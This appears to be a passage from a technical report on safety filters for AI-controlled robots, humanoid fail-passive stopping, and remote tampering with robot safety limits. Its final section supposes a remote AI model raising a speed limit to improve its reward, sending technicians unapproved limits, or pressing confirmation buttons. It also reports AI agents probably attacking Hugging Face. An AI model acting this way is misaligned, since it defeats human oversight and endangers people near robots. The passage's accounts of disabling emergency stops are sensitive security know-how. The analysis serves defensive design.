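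*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) points out that a barrier function does not itself check whether the state estimate is valid. The paper, whose author heads a company in this field, describes a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop, including a margin. A hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, but an outdated map shows the aisle as free. The model proposes a shortcut, the instruction is harmless, and a motion controller that relies on the map accepts the command. A guard therefore also needs to check that its sensor data are recent and plausible, and to stop the robot if they are not.

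The guard's model of the robot can also be wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking rate to 2 m/s², the base hits the obstacle at 1.06 m/s. If instead the brakes act 0.1 seconds later than expected, it hits at 1.10 m/s. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study how well the guarantee holds when the real dynamics differ from the model. For a large error of this kind, the designer needs to assume a lower braking rate or have a way to measure the real one.

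Disturbances are outside forces such as slopes and pushes. A robust guard must keep the robot safe under every disturbance up to a stated bound. If the designer allows for a 3-degree ramp, which reduces the braking rate by about 0.5 m/s², the guard brakes at 0.32 m. On a 6-degree downhill ramp, the robot would then hit the obstacle at about 0.57 m/s. The walking speed that a shield assumes for people is also such a bound, and someone who runs exceeds it.

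Barrier functions also need the solver to finish on time, but the solver in Parma and colleagues' controller sometimes didn't. A filter could brake the robot whenever the solver runs late.

A wrong braking rate can affect a whole fleet, just as a wrong stored limit can. If a new floor coating lets robots brake at only 2 m/s², every guard in that building will brake too late. Each robot could test for this by braking hard in an empty area at the start of a shift and lowering the braking rate in its formula if it takes too long to stop.

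## Do safety filters work on today's robot foundation models?

The guards described so far take the distance to an obstacle as given. A vision-language-action model (VLA) works from camera images and doesn't output that distance, so its filter has to get it from somewhere else. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups added barrier functions or learned monitors to robot policies, mostly in simulation. The simulated collision filters prevented most collisions, but each still let the robot hit something in at least one attempt in six.

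### What the experiments measured

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS and a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, to test it. The benchmark places an obstacle, such as a wine bottle or a milk carton, close to the item a robot arm has to pick up or in the arm's path. It has 32 scenarios with 50 attempts each. An attempt counts as a collision if the obstacle moves at all, even if the robot completes its task.

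The paper tested AEGIS on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Without the filter, the model avoided collisions in 18.69% of attempts, and AEGIS raised this to 77.85%. Task success also rose from 50.88% to 68.13%, partly because a toppled obstacle often blocks the object the robot needs. The paper reports these gains as 59.16% and 17.25%, but both are percentage-point differences. With the filter on, the robot still hit an obstacle in about 350 of the 1,600 attempts.

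AEGIS corrects each movement after the model has chosen it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that makes corrections while the model is still generating its movements. π0.5 generates them by flow matching, which refines random numbers into a short series of movements in ten steps. After each step, the method predicts the gripper's path. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the method makes the smallest change that restores the clearance, and the model continues refining from there.

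This method avoided collisions in 82.81% of attempts and completed 81.62% of tasks. The gain over AEGIS was largest on long tasks, where success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. A likely reason, which Hu and colleagues had already noticed, is that the model may behave erratically after AEGIS pushes the arm into a position that is rare in the training data.

However, English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find its obstacle in camera images. Their figures for AEGIS are identical to those in the original paper, so the comparison favours the newer method. Even with exact positions, the robot still collided in 17% of attempts. The method protects only the gripper, not the arm, and its simplified shapes can underestimate the clearance that some objects need.

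Two groups tested their methods on real robot arms. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, an anonymous project page, reports more than 150 trials on the SO-101, a small arm. Its method also corrects movements while the model generates them. The method kept the arm out of forbidden areas in 100% of trials, compared with 15% for the unguarded model and 68.18% for a filter applied after generation. The forbidden areas were a flat plane above the table and a sphere, both defined in advance, so the filter did not have to recognise anything. The page gives the total number of trials but not the number for each method. If about 50 trials used the new method, its true violation rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

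*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) adds a monitor to a smaller policy that learned one task at a time from 45 demonstrations. The monitor scores whether the target is visible, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper can grasp it, then predicts the worst combined score over the rest of the task. If the prediction is negative, the monitor adjusts the movement until the prediction turns positive, or halts after ten tries. On a real Franka arm, task success rose from 20–25% to 100% in two tasks, with 50 trials per condition. The 25% figure can't be exact, since 25% of 50 is not a whole number. "Safety" here means completing the task as demonstrated, so the result is little evidence that the monitor would prevent collisions with people.

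The table also includes KNOWS, a filter that gets part of its information from inside π0.5 (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Your Model Already Knows*). The figures for KNOWS are averages over SafeLIBERO's four task groups.

| Filter | Test | Result without filter | Result with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, by Hu and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 19% collision-free | 78% collision-free |
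| Guidance by English and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 19% collision-free | 83% collision-free |
| KNOWS, by Park and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 18% collision-free | 73% collision-free |
| KNOWS, by Park and colleagues | Simulation, moving obstacles | 24% collision-free | 73% collision-free |
| *Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* | SO-101 arm, fixed plane and sphere | 15% without violation | 100% without violation |
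| TAIL-Safe, by Ahmed and Begum | Franka arm, two grasping tasks | 20–25% task success | 100% task success |

### One mistake that misleads both

AEGIS finds its obstacle in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector locates that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the region into a cloud of 3D points. The software discards the farthest 20% of them as noise and keeps the largest cluster.
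4. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points, and a barrier function keeps the gripper away from it.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in this chain and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't model. The language model may name the wrong object, the detector may mark the wrong region, or the clean-up may remove real points and leave the ellipsoid too small. The filter also protects only one object at a time, so if two bottles stand beside a bowl, the robot may avoid one and hit the other.

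KNOWS instead treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is about to pick up. It identifies that object using the VLA's attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the model's output. Park and colleagues found a few heads in π0.5 that reliably focus on the object the arm is approaching. They chose one head based on four trial runs and used it in all their main experiments. A separate tracker follows the objects' positions.

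Using the VLA's attention to identify the target saves time, but it makes the filter depend on the model it guards. Suppose a sticker on a bottle draws the VLA's attention, and the arm reaches for the bottle instead of a cup. The filter reads the same attention, identifies the bottle as the target, and removes it from the list of obstacles. A bad model update could have the same effect.

Park and colleagues' data suggest that the attention signal is weaker when the model is doing badly. They recorded attention in 80 attempts at long tasks, 36 of which failed. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the success had the stronger early focus on the target 89% of the time. They present this as a possible warning sign, which it may well be, but it also means that the filter tends to have poorer information in attempts that fail. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats everything as an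 obstacle, which helps when attention is scattered but not when it is firmly on the wrong object.

Shared perception can make the VLA and the filter fail together much more often. Suppose each of the 1,000 robots in the example fleet performs 100 tasks a day, the VLA commands a dangerous movement in 1% of them, and the filter misses 1% of dangerous movements. If these errors are independent, both fail in one task out of 10,000, or ten times a day across the fleet. If half of the VLA's dangerous commands result from perception errors that also make the filter miss the danger, both fail about 500 times a day.

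### Answers that are out of date

A filter can also be wrong because the scene has changed. Park and colleagues added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. With a comparison filter that received the exact position of one obstacle at the start but never updated it, the robot collided in 71% of attempts, hardly better than the 76% without any filter. With KNOWS, which updates obstacle positions 20 times a second, it collided in 27%. The paper reports this difference as a 43% improvement, again in percentage points.

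With fixed obstacles, KNOWS had more collisions than this comparison filter in seven of eight settings, as one might expect, since the comparison filter starts with exact positions. Frequent updates also take a lot of computing. On a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, KNOWS needed an average of 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, which leaves almost no room for a slow step.

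Identifying an object usually takes longer than measuring its position. Suppose a vision-language model on the example robot takes 0.3 seconds to classify an object as a person or not, and a new result arrives every 0.5 seconds. Just before the next result arrives, the current one is based on an image 0.8 seconds old, and a person can walk 1.28 m in that time. A robot that relies on a "no person" result for the whole interval may pass much too close to someone who has just arrived.

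The robot could avoid this problem by always assuming that an object is a person, but it would then stop for every crate. As a compromise, some engineers have proposed making the safety margin depend on the age of the verdict. Right after a "no person" verdict, the robot may pass close to the object, and the margin then widens until a new verdict arrives. The software has to count the age from the moment the camera took the image. If it starts counting when the verdict arrives, it treats every verdict as 0.3 seconds younger than it is, and a person can walk 48 cm in that time.

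### How independent are the filters?

The table applies the three tests of independence to the filters as their developers tested them. None passes all three.

| Filter | Separate computing | Separate sensing | Limits that commands cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Partly: a separate step, but on the same workstation | No: it shares a camera view with the VLA | No: the task instruction helps to decide what counts as an obstacle |
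| KNOWS | Partly: a separate graphics card in the same workstation | No: it shares a camera and reads the target from the VLA | No: the VLA's attention removes an object from the list |
| Guidance by English and colleagues | No: it runs while the VLA generates movements | Untested: the simulator supplied the positions | Partly: the obstacle list is separate, but new model software could omit the filter |
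| *Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* | No: it runs while the VLA generates movements | Yes for the fixed plane and sphere, which need no camera | Partly: the areas are fixed, but new model software could omit the filter |
| TAIL-Safe | Partly: a separate step after the policy | No: one score uses the policy's own image encoder | Partly: the monitor is trained in advance, but it reads the policy's encoding of the scene |

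A filter that works during flow matching has to run wherever the VLA runs. If that is a remote server, an intruder there could switch off the filter and send bad movements to every robot at once. Such a filter can still be useful, because it produces smoother detours and should reduce emergency stops. A safety controller on the robot could enforce the same flat plane as a virtual wall, even if the server's filter isn't working.

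AEGIS and KNOWS could in principle run on a separate computer with their own cameras, but AEGIS would have to stop using the task instruction to select its obstacle, and KNOWS would need another way to identify the target. Without trustworthy information about the target, a filter would have to treat every object as an obstacle, and the robot could never pick anything up. To avoid this, a person on site could approve a list of objects that the robot may touch.

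### A theorem, a benchmark score and a certificate

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, assuming that the filter has identified the right object and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The collisions in the benchmark happened when an assumption was false or when another part of the arm hit something, so they don't disprove the theorem.

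The paper also plots the barrier value during several runs, and it never fell below zero. This confirms that the calculated ellipsoids did not overlap, but if an ellipsoid is too small, the gripper can hit the real bottle while the barrier value stays positive. Park and colleagues make a weaker claim for KNOWS. They simplified the separation formula and describe the result as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

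A benchmark score doesn't depend on those assumptions, since it measures what happened. But it applies only to the scenes in the benchmark, and it covers little operating time. With AEGIS, attempts lasted about 13 seconds on average, so the 1,600 attempts add up to less than six hours. Even if there had been no collisions, we could conclude only that they happen less than about once every two hours, at 95% confidence. In fact, about 61 attempts per hour of simulated operation included a collision.

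That rate can't be compared directly with the Performance Level d (PL d) limit of one dangerous hardware failure per million hours, because SafeLIBERO is designed to provoke collisions. Still, a filter can greatly improve on an unguarded VLA and be far less reliable than people expect a safety function to be.

Certifying a safety filter requires more evidence than a theorem or a benchmark provides. For AEGIS, the developer would have to specify which objects the filter must detect, in what lighting and at what distance, how quickly it must respond, and what the robot does if the language model gives no usable answer. The developer would then have to show that the whole system, from the camera to the brakes, meets this specification even when faults occur. None of the five works reports having done this.

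### Should a safety function contain AI?

Learned perception can detect hazards that certified sensors miss, such as a hand above a laser scanner's plane or a bottle on the table. Without a safety filter, π0.5 hit obstacles in about four out of five attempts on SafeLIBERO, and an arm can hit an obstacle without breaking any speed limit. A filter that prevents most of these collisions is valuable even if it fails fairly often.

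The main objection to a monitor like TAIL-Safe's is that it is hard to put a limit on how often it fails. In tests on held-out data, TAIL-Safe's monitor had a false-safe rate of 0.84%, but that figure applies only to conditions like those in the data. Ahmed and Begum warn that the predictions become unreliable if an object is moved more than 5 cm from its expected position or rotated by more than 30 degrees. An attacker or a bad update can also create conditions that the tests did not include.

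Adding more networks doesn't necessarily help. Ahmed and Begum trained five versions of their policy from different random starting points and used disagreement between them as a warning of failure. This was barely better than guessing (it scored 0.525, where 0.5 is chance) because the versions tended to agree on the same wrong movement.

Standards bodies have begun to address the question. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

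- AI can be part of the safety function, as when a neural network detects people.
- A safety function without AI can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a safety controller limits an arm driven by a VLA.
- AI can help to design a safety function, as when a language model extracts a distance rule from a standard.

The introduction reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) explains why using AI inside a safety function is the difficult case. Developers can show that a model meets functional safety requirements if it reflects a well-understood physical relationship. This is hard when the model is neither transparent nor complete, as with most large neural networks. Continuous retraining makes it harder, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested.

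TR 5469 classifies AI technology by how well it can comply with existing safety standards, and uses of AI by their effect on the final system. It also describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, much like the guards in the previous section. But it is a technical report, so it offers information and methods instead of binding requirements.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill part of this gap. It will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to a BSI proposal, existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, states that the requirements are intended for use with existing functional safety standards. The specification would therefore not replace ISO 13849-1 or its Performance Levels. The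 comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

Until developers can certify learned perception, an integrator can use it only to tighten a robot's safety limits. Suppose the safety controller always caps the example arm at 0.54 m/s, the speed calculated earlier for a blow to the chest, and a learned detector can only lower that cap. If the detector misses a person, a blow to the chest still stays within the permitted force. If the detector could also raise the cap when it detects nobody, the arm could hit a missed person at a higher speed.

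## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

Nearly every safety layer described so far ends by stopping the robot, which is safe for most machines because of how their brakes work. In a typical robot arm, springs press the brakes shut and electric current holds them open. If the power fails, the brakes close and hold the arm in place without software, sensors or energy. Engineers call a machine fail-passive if losing power brings it to its safe state.

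A humanoid robot is not fail-passive, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it fell like a stiff, uniform rod of length L, the top would hit the floor at:

v = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) = 7.3 m/s

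The fall would release about 1,150 joules, roughly 500 times the energy of the example arm moving at 0.54 m/s, its safe speed for contact with a person's chest. A real robot would partly fold at the knees, but it could still hit someone standing well over a metre away.

A humanoid can fall when it loses power, but Brandt notes in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a defect or a software error can also cause a fall. He is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, whose arms compete with humanoids for some jobs, but the physics is not in dispute.

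### The fail-passive gap

Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Existing standards show how to certify a stop that removes power, but a humanoid's balance software must keep working while the robot stops. The researchers built a work cell to find out where certification fails.

In the cell, a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid carries a one-inch cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. A stop works as follows:

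1. Someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, and a fail-safe input module passes the signal on.
2. A safety PLC, an industrial computer built for safety functions, decides that the robot must stop.
3. The PLC sends the command by wireless link, using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks messages so that the receiver notices lost or altered ones.
4. A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and tells the walking software to halt.
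5. The robot comes to a standstill and keeps balancing.

The robot can't move again until a person has acknowledged the stop. If messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer triggers the same halt.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a conventional Siemens emergency stop in which two contactors, or heavy-duty switches, cut the motor power.

| Part of the chain | Conventional stop, dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
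|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Existing methods apply, but nobody has calculated a rate yet |
| Decision | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Existing methods apply, but nobody has calculated a rate yet |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No established rate |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No total |

The conventional stop reaches Performance Level e (PL e). If every robot in the example fleet had one, the fleet would have a dangerous failure about once every 34 years. No such figure exists for the humanoid cell, because the wireless command and the balance software replace the contactors. Nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously or how many of its faults the robot would detect.

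The timing budget splits at the same point.

| Step | Time | Do existing standards cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety PLC completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a 192 ms limit | Yes |
| Robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot reaches a balanced stop | 0.3–1.0 s | No |

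Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, of which the two uncovered steps take about 1.0 second. Their total uses the normal wireless delay, and it rises to 1.27 seconds if the delay reaches the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows.

A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 m in 1.27 seconds. The curtain would therefore have to be further from the robot than the cell's 1.5 m width, even before allowing for the robot's own movement. If the robot were walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, the curtain could need to be about half a metre further away.

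Ding and colleagues also tested connection failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the PLC, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true rate of falls in such events could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The group plans to report stopping distances and the rate of false stops in a follow-up study.

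Braking harder can also push the robot further off balance than it can correct. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but mid-step it usually has to put its foot down in the right place before it can stand still. The safety distance therefore has to allow for the longest stopping time at any point in the step.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop, which ends by cutting the power. But the robot needs power to stay standing, so category 2, which leaves the power on, seems at least as close.

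### How Digit's safety system developed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell when communication with the controller failed.

Agility next put a safety PLC on the robot, which could intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, so that a lost connection led to a controlled halt, and a handheld control for on-site staff. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the PLC provides safety functions at Performance Level d (PL d). That rating alone doesn't show that the balance software will keep the robot standing. Agility concluded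 that the additions still could not guarantee people's safety, and put every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5 is meant to work without an enclosure. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes an Agility executive who argues that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. The robot uses AI algorithms and several sensors to detect people nearby, and can then walk around them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone gets too close.

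Sitting down could help close the fail-passive gap. If the seated robot stays put without power, it is in a safe state that no longer depends on its balance software. But it still needs that software to sit down, and it needs working detection to trigger the move. Because Digit 5's detection uses AI, there is also the question of how to certify a neural network inside a safety function.

Agility had not announced a completed certification for Digit 5 when the robot launched. In June 2026, NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's safety computer, said the two companies would first use NVIDIA's inspection lab to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity. A third party would then carry out the final certification. In September, Agility's chief technology officer said the company was still building the safety case, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia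 per evitare gli urti*. Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, which machines need to be sold in the European Union.

Agility says its previous model, Digit 4, passed an independent evaluation against US workplace safety standards on a customer's production line, according to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*. Digit 4 worked behind barriers, so the result can't show that Digit 5 is safe without them.

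Experience from earlier models also provides limited evidence. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, this would show only that such failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. PL d requires less than once every million hours.

### A standard for robots that balance

Existing standards leave out robots like Digit. BSI explains in its entry on the proposed new standard that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not their use at industrial sites.

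ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that work on it was approved in May 2025, ZDNet Korea reports. She expects publication around May 2028, which she considers fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot with legs or wheels that has to balance actively.

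ISO lists the document as a committee draft, an early version that the committee is reviewing. The next version will need approval from at least 75% of the national members that vote, and a vote on a final draft will follow (ISO, 2026). DIN lists a planned European version and several exclusions, including robots that carry dangerous loads such as molten metal. The standard will apply only to industrial sites, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home.

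In North America, A3 is preparing a technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, on the same kind of robot. According to Punto Informatico, it was still unfinished in September 2026. Agility is helping to write both documents, but it plans to start general sales of Digit 5 by the end of 2027, several months before the target date for ISO 25785-1. Early customers will therefore probably have to judge the robot's safety without a finished standard for it.

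### Loads, vehicles and drones

The same problem affects other machines that a remote model might control. The table shows what a power cut could do to each machine and which exit state (the condition it should end in) might be safer.

| Machine | Effect of a power cut | Possible exit state | What the exit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a 5 kg crate by suction, 1.5 m above the floor | The crate may drop and land at 5.4 m/s | Crate resting on a stable surface | Grip, a clear surface, arm control |
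| Car on a motorway | It rolls to a halt in a live lane | Parked on the hard shoulder | Steering, road detection, a gap in traffic |
| Drone at a height of 50 m | It falls and lands at up to 31 m/s | Landed on clear ground | Motors, position data, enough battery |

Even a controlled stop can leave a car in danger. Suppose a car has stopped just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) sees it from 80 m away. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², they will hit the stopped car at about 20 m/s.

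A drone can stop by hovering, but only while its battery lasts. If it has five minutes of charge left and needs four to fly home, it must leave within a minute or land somewhere else. A robot arm can also stop in a dangerous position. If it has trapped someone's hand, locking the brakes may keep the hand trapped, so the safety layer may have to back the arm off or let a person push it away.

### Planning the exit

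An operator may withdraw a remote model's permission to control a robot because of a suspected intrusion or a bad update, even if the robot is working properly. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that interrupting a physical action halfway can create new risks. Engineers should therefore approve exit states in advance. Some may already exist in a plant's safety functions, in PackML (which defines operating states for packaging machines) or in ISA-88 (which defines structures for batch production), but someone has to check that they cover every action.

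For the example robot, the approved exit could depend on the stage of the task. The robot brakes if it is driving with an empty gripper, but if it is holding a crate over a shelf, it lowers the crate first. Lowering the crate 0.8 m at 0.2 m/s takes 4 seconds, so the robot has to keep moving after its permission has ended.

The robot could be misused during this delay. Gill-Lakhowal notes that an action can be safe but unauthorised, so the exit should contain only the movements needed to reach rest, and shouldn't let the robot finish its delivery. The robot also has to store the exit locally. A server may trigger the exit, but if the remote model could rewrite it, a bad model could present a harmful movement as the way to stop.

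The robot must also keep enough battery, working sensors and clear space to complete the exit. If the shelf is no longer free, the robot needs a second option, such as holding the crate still until a person arrives. A timer should limit how long each option may take.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. About 300 such tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of withdrawals go wrong. The operator should also record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit.

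### When the backup is complex too

The backup for a wheeled base only has to brake, which keeps it simple enough to verify. A humanoid's backup has to estimate the robot's posture, coordinate many joints and choose where to put its feet. A car's backup may have to recognise a hard shoulder and judge the traffic. A safety layer with a backup like these relies on the kind of complex software it was meant to make unnecessary.

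The backup may also share components with the system it guards. In the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop command runs alongside the balance software on the robot's onboard computer, which has no safety rating. If that computer crashed, the robot could lose the ability both to receive the command and to stand.

Ding and colleagues describe a neural network that could help. It predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. The network in effect estimates the robot's safe set. But it gives a probability, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so it can't replace evidence about how often the balance software fails.

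Such a backup can still be independent of the remote model if it runs entirely on the robot and the model's updates can't change it. A bad command would then not disable it, although a bug of its own might. Engineers can also shorten the time the robot depends on it by making the robot sit down when it stops. Suppose the balance software fails on average once every 1,000 hours. If 1,000 stopped robots each stood for eight hours, about eight would fall. If each sat down within two seconds and stayed stable without power, the expected number of falls would be about 0.0006. Sitting down would not help a robot that stopped because its balance software had already failed, so people would still need to stay out of its falling range or behind a barrier.

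## Can the limits be changed from a distance?

Every guard described so far relies on stored numbers, such as a speed limit, a zone boundary or a braking rate, and will enforce them even if they are wrong. Security researchers have shown that intruders could change the safety settings of some commercial robots.

### How a configuration changes

Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had no specific rules for setting safety parameters through software. The 2025 edition calls for checksums, identifiers and protection against unauthorised changes. On the example robot, raising the tool-speed limit from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s could work like this:

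1. A technician logs in to the configuration tool with a password and enters the new limit.
2. The tool calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all the settings, and sends both to the safety controller.
3. The safety controller recalculates the checksum from the settings it received and rejects them if the two numbers differ.
4. The controller displays the stored settings. The technician compares them with the approved document and presses a button on the robot to confirm.
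5. The technician tests the new limit and records the checksum, so that others can later see whether the configuration has changed.

A 32-bit checksum catches almost all accidental errors, since random damage has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing the same checksum. It doesn't stop an intruder, who can change the limit and calculate the matching checksum. A digital signature guards against this because the operator signs the configuration with a secret key, and the robot checks it with a public key that can't create new signatures.

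A valid signature shows who approved a configuration, but not that it suits a particular robot. If an operator signed a file setting a 2.0 m/s limit for robots in a fenced area, the signature would also be valid on a robot that works among people. The signed file therefore has to include the robot's serial number and a version number that lets the robot refuse outdated files.

The table compares two kinds of intruder. One can read messages on the robot's network and send new ones. The other controls the update channel, the service that delivers software and settings to the robots.

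| Protection | Intruder on the network | Intruder in the update channel |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Works if it is unique, hard to guess and always encrypted | Fails if new software can skip the password check |
| Checksum | Fails, because the intruder can calculate a new one | Fails for the same reason |
| Signed update | Works while the signing key stays secret | Works only if the update service can't use the key |
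| Sign-off at the robot | Works if the person checks the values | Works only if new software can't skip the confirmation |
| Hardware key or switch | Works while locked | Works while locked, if the switch physically blocks writing to the memory |

An intruder in the update channel is harder to stop because most of these protections are software. Even a key switch fails if it only sends a signal that new software can ignore. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, recommends signed firmware and secure boot, in which a device checks its software's signature every time it starts. It also recommends hardware interlocks, which don't depend on that software.

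A signature also reveals a file that was damaged by accident, but it doesn't help if the operator signed the wrong speed limit.

### What researchers found on real robots

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues argued that an industrial robot must sense its surroundings precisely, execute its control logic correctly and keep operators safe. They showed that an intruder could use software flaws to undermine all three.

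Dark Reading's *Researchers Hack Industrial Robot* describes a related demonstration on an ABB robot. The robot's code worked as expected but with the wrong configuration, so its straight lines were slightly off and the product had a 2 mm defect. A deviation that small would not normally break a safety limit. Trend Micro, a security company that took part in the research, reports in *Rogue Robots* that ABB welcomed the researchers' suggestions and quickly began working on a response.

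In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive remotely changed the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm and disabled its emergency functions by combining six weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that they found nearly 50 weaknesses in products from six makers, in areas such as authentication, communication and default settings.

Rethink Robotics, another of the six makers, had fixed its flaws before IOActive published the details, but Universal Robots had not. In Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, a Universal Robots manager replied that the company was aware of the report, monitored potential vulnerabilities and put its products through rigorous safety certification. The certification didn't address the finding, because a Performance Level doesn't cover attacks.

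The case of MiR, a Danish maker of mobile robots, shows how hard such a change can be to notice. Robots MiR shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on their safety PLC. According to MiR's *PSA-007* (2021), an intruder on the robot's internal network could use these passwords to disable the emergency stop function. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and MiR considers it especially critical when combined with another flaw that could let outsiders into the internal network.

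NIST's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), the entry in the US vulnerability database, specifies that the affected stop is the one for objects too close to the robot. Navigation would still work, which makes the change hard to detect "before something happens". The robot would probably still steer around people and pallets, so staff would have no reason to suspect that the stop was missing.

Since June 2020, MiR has supplied every robot with a unique password on a printed sheet. It asks owners of older robots to change the password themselves. Neither MiR nor NIST reports an attack that used the flaw.

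A physical test would reveal the missing stop. If staff test each robot every six months, a change on a single robot would go unnoticed for three months on average. A change to many robots is easier to find. If an intruder has altered 5% of the example fleet, testing about 60 randomly chosen robots gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered robot.

A newer flaw, which also scores 9.8, affected PolyScope 5, the operating software of Universal Robots arms. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports that an intruder could take over the robot controller without logging in if a particular network service was on and reachable. Universal Robots released a fix and urged all users to install it. The company also said its robots are not designed to be directly accessible from the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the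 flaw when it became public. TechRadar doesn't say whether an intruder could also have changed the safety limits.

Attacks on refrigeration controllers give an idea of how many sites can be hit remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* describes attackers who remotely raised temperatures in supermarkets, spoiling food and in some cases starting fires. The first wave hit as many as 700 sites. The affected controllers included old models that no longer received security updates and newer ones with outdated software.

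### When the model is the intruder

The intruders in these cases are people, but a remote model could also be the intruder. It already has an authorised connection to every robot, and current models can write software and find flaws in it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that the company's own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though no robot was involved.

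A model could interfere with a limit even without a hostile goal. If its training rewards deliveries per hour and a speed limit keeps interrupting the work, raising the limit would improve its score. An operator should therefore keep configuration passwords and signing keys out of every file, log and tool that the model can access. Putting the configuration tool on a network that the model's server can't reach also helps.

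Sign-off by a person protects less if the model can send that person messages. A technician who receives a plausible message with a new limit and its checksum may confirm both without noticing that nobody approved them. The approved values therefore have to reach the technician by a route that the model can't influence, such as a signed document from the integrator.

A model that controls robot arms may also be able to press buttons. If one robot can reach another's confirmation button, a press doesn't prove that a person is present. A removable key that staff keep in a locked cabinet is better evidence.

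### What the standard requires

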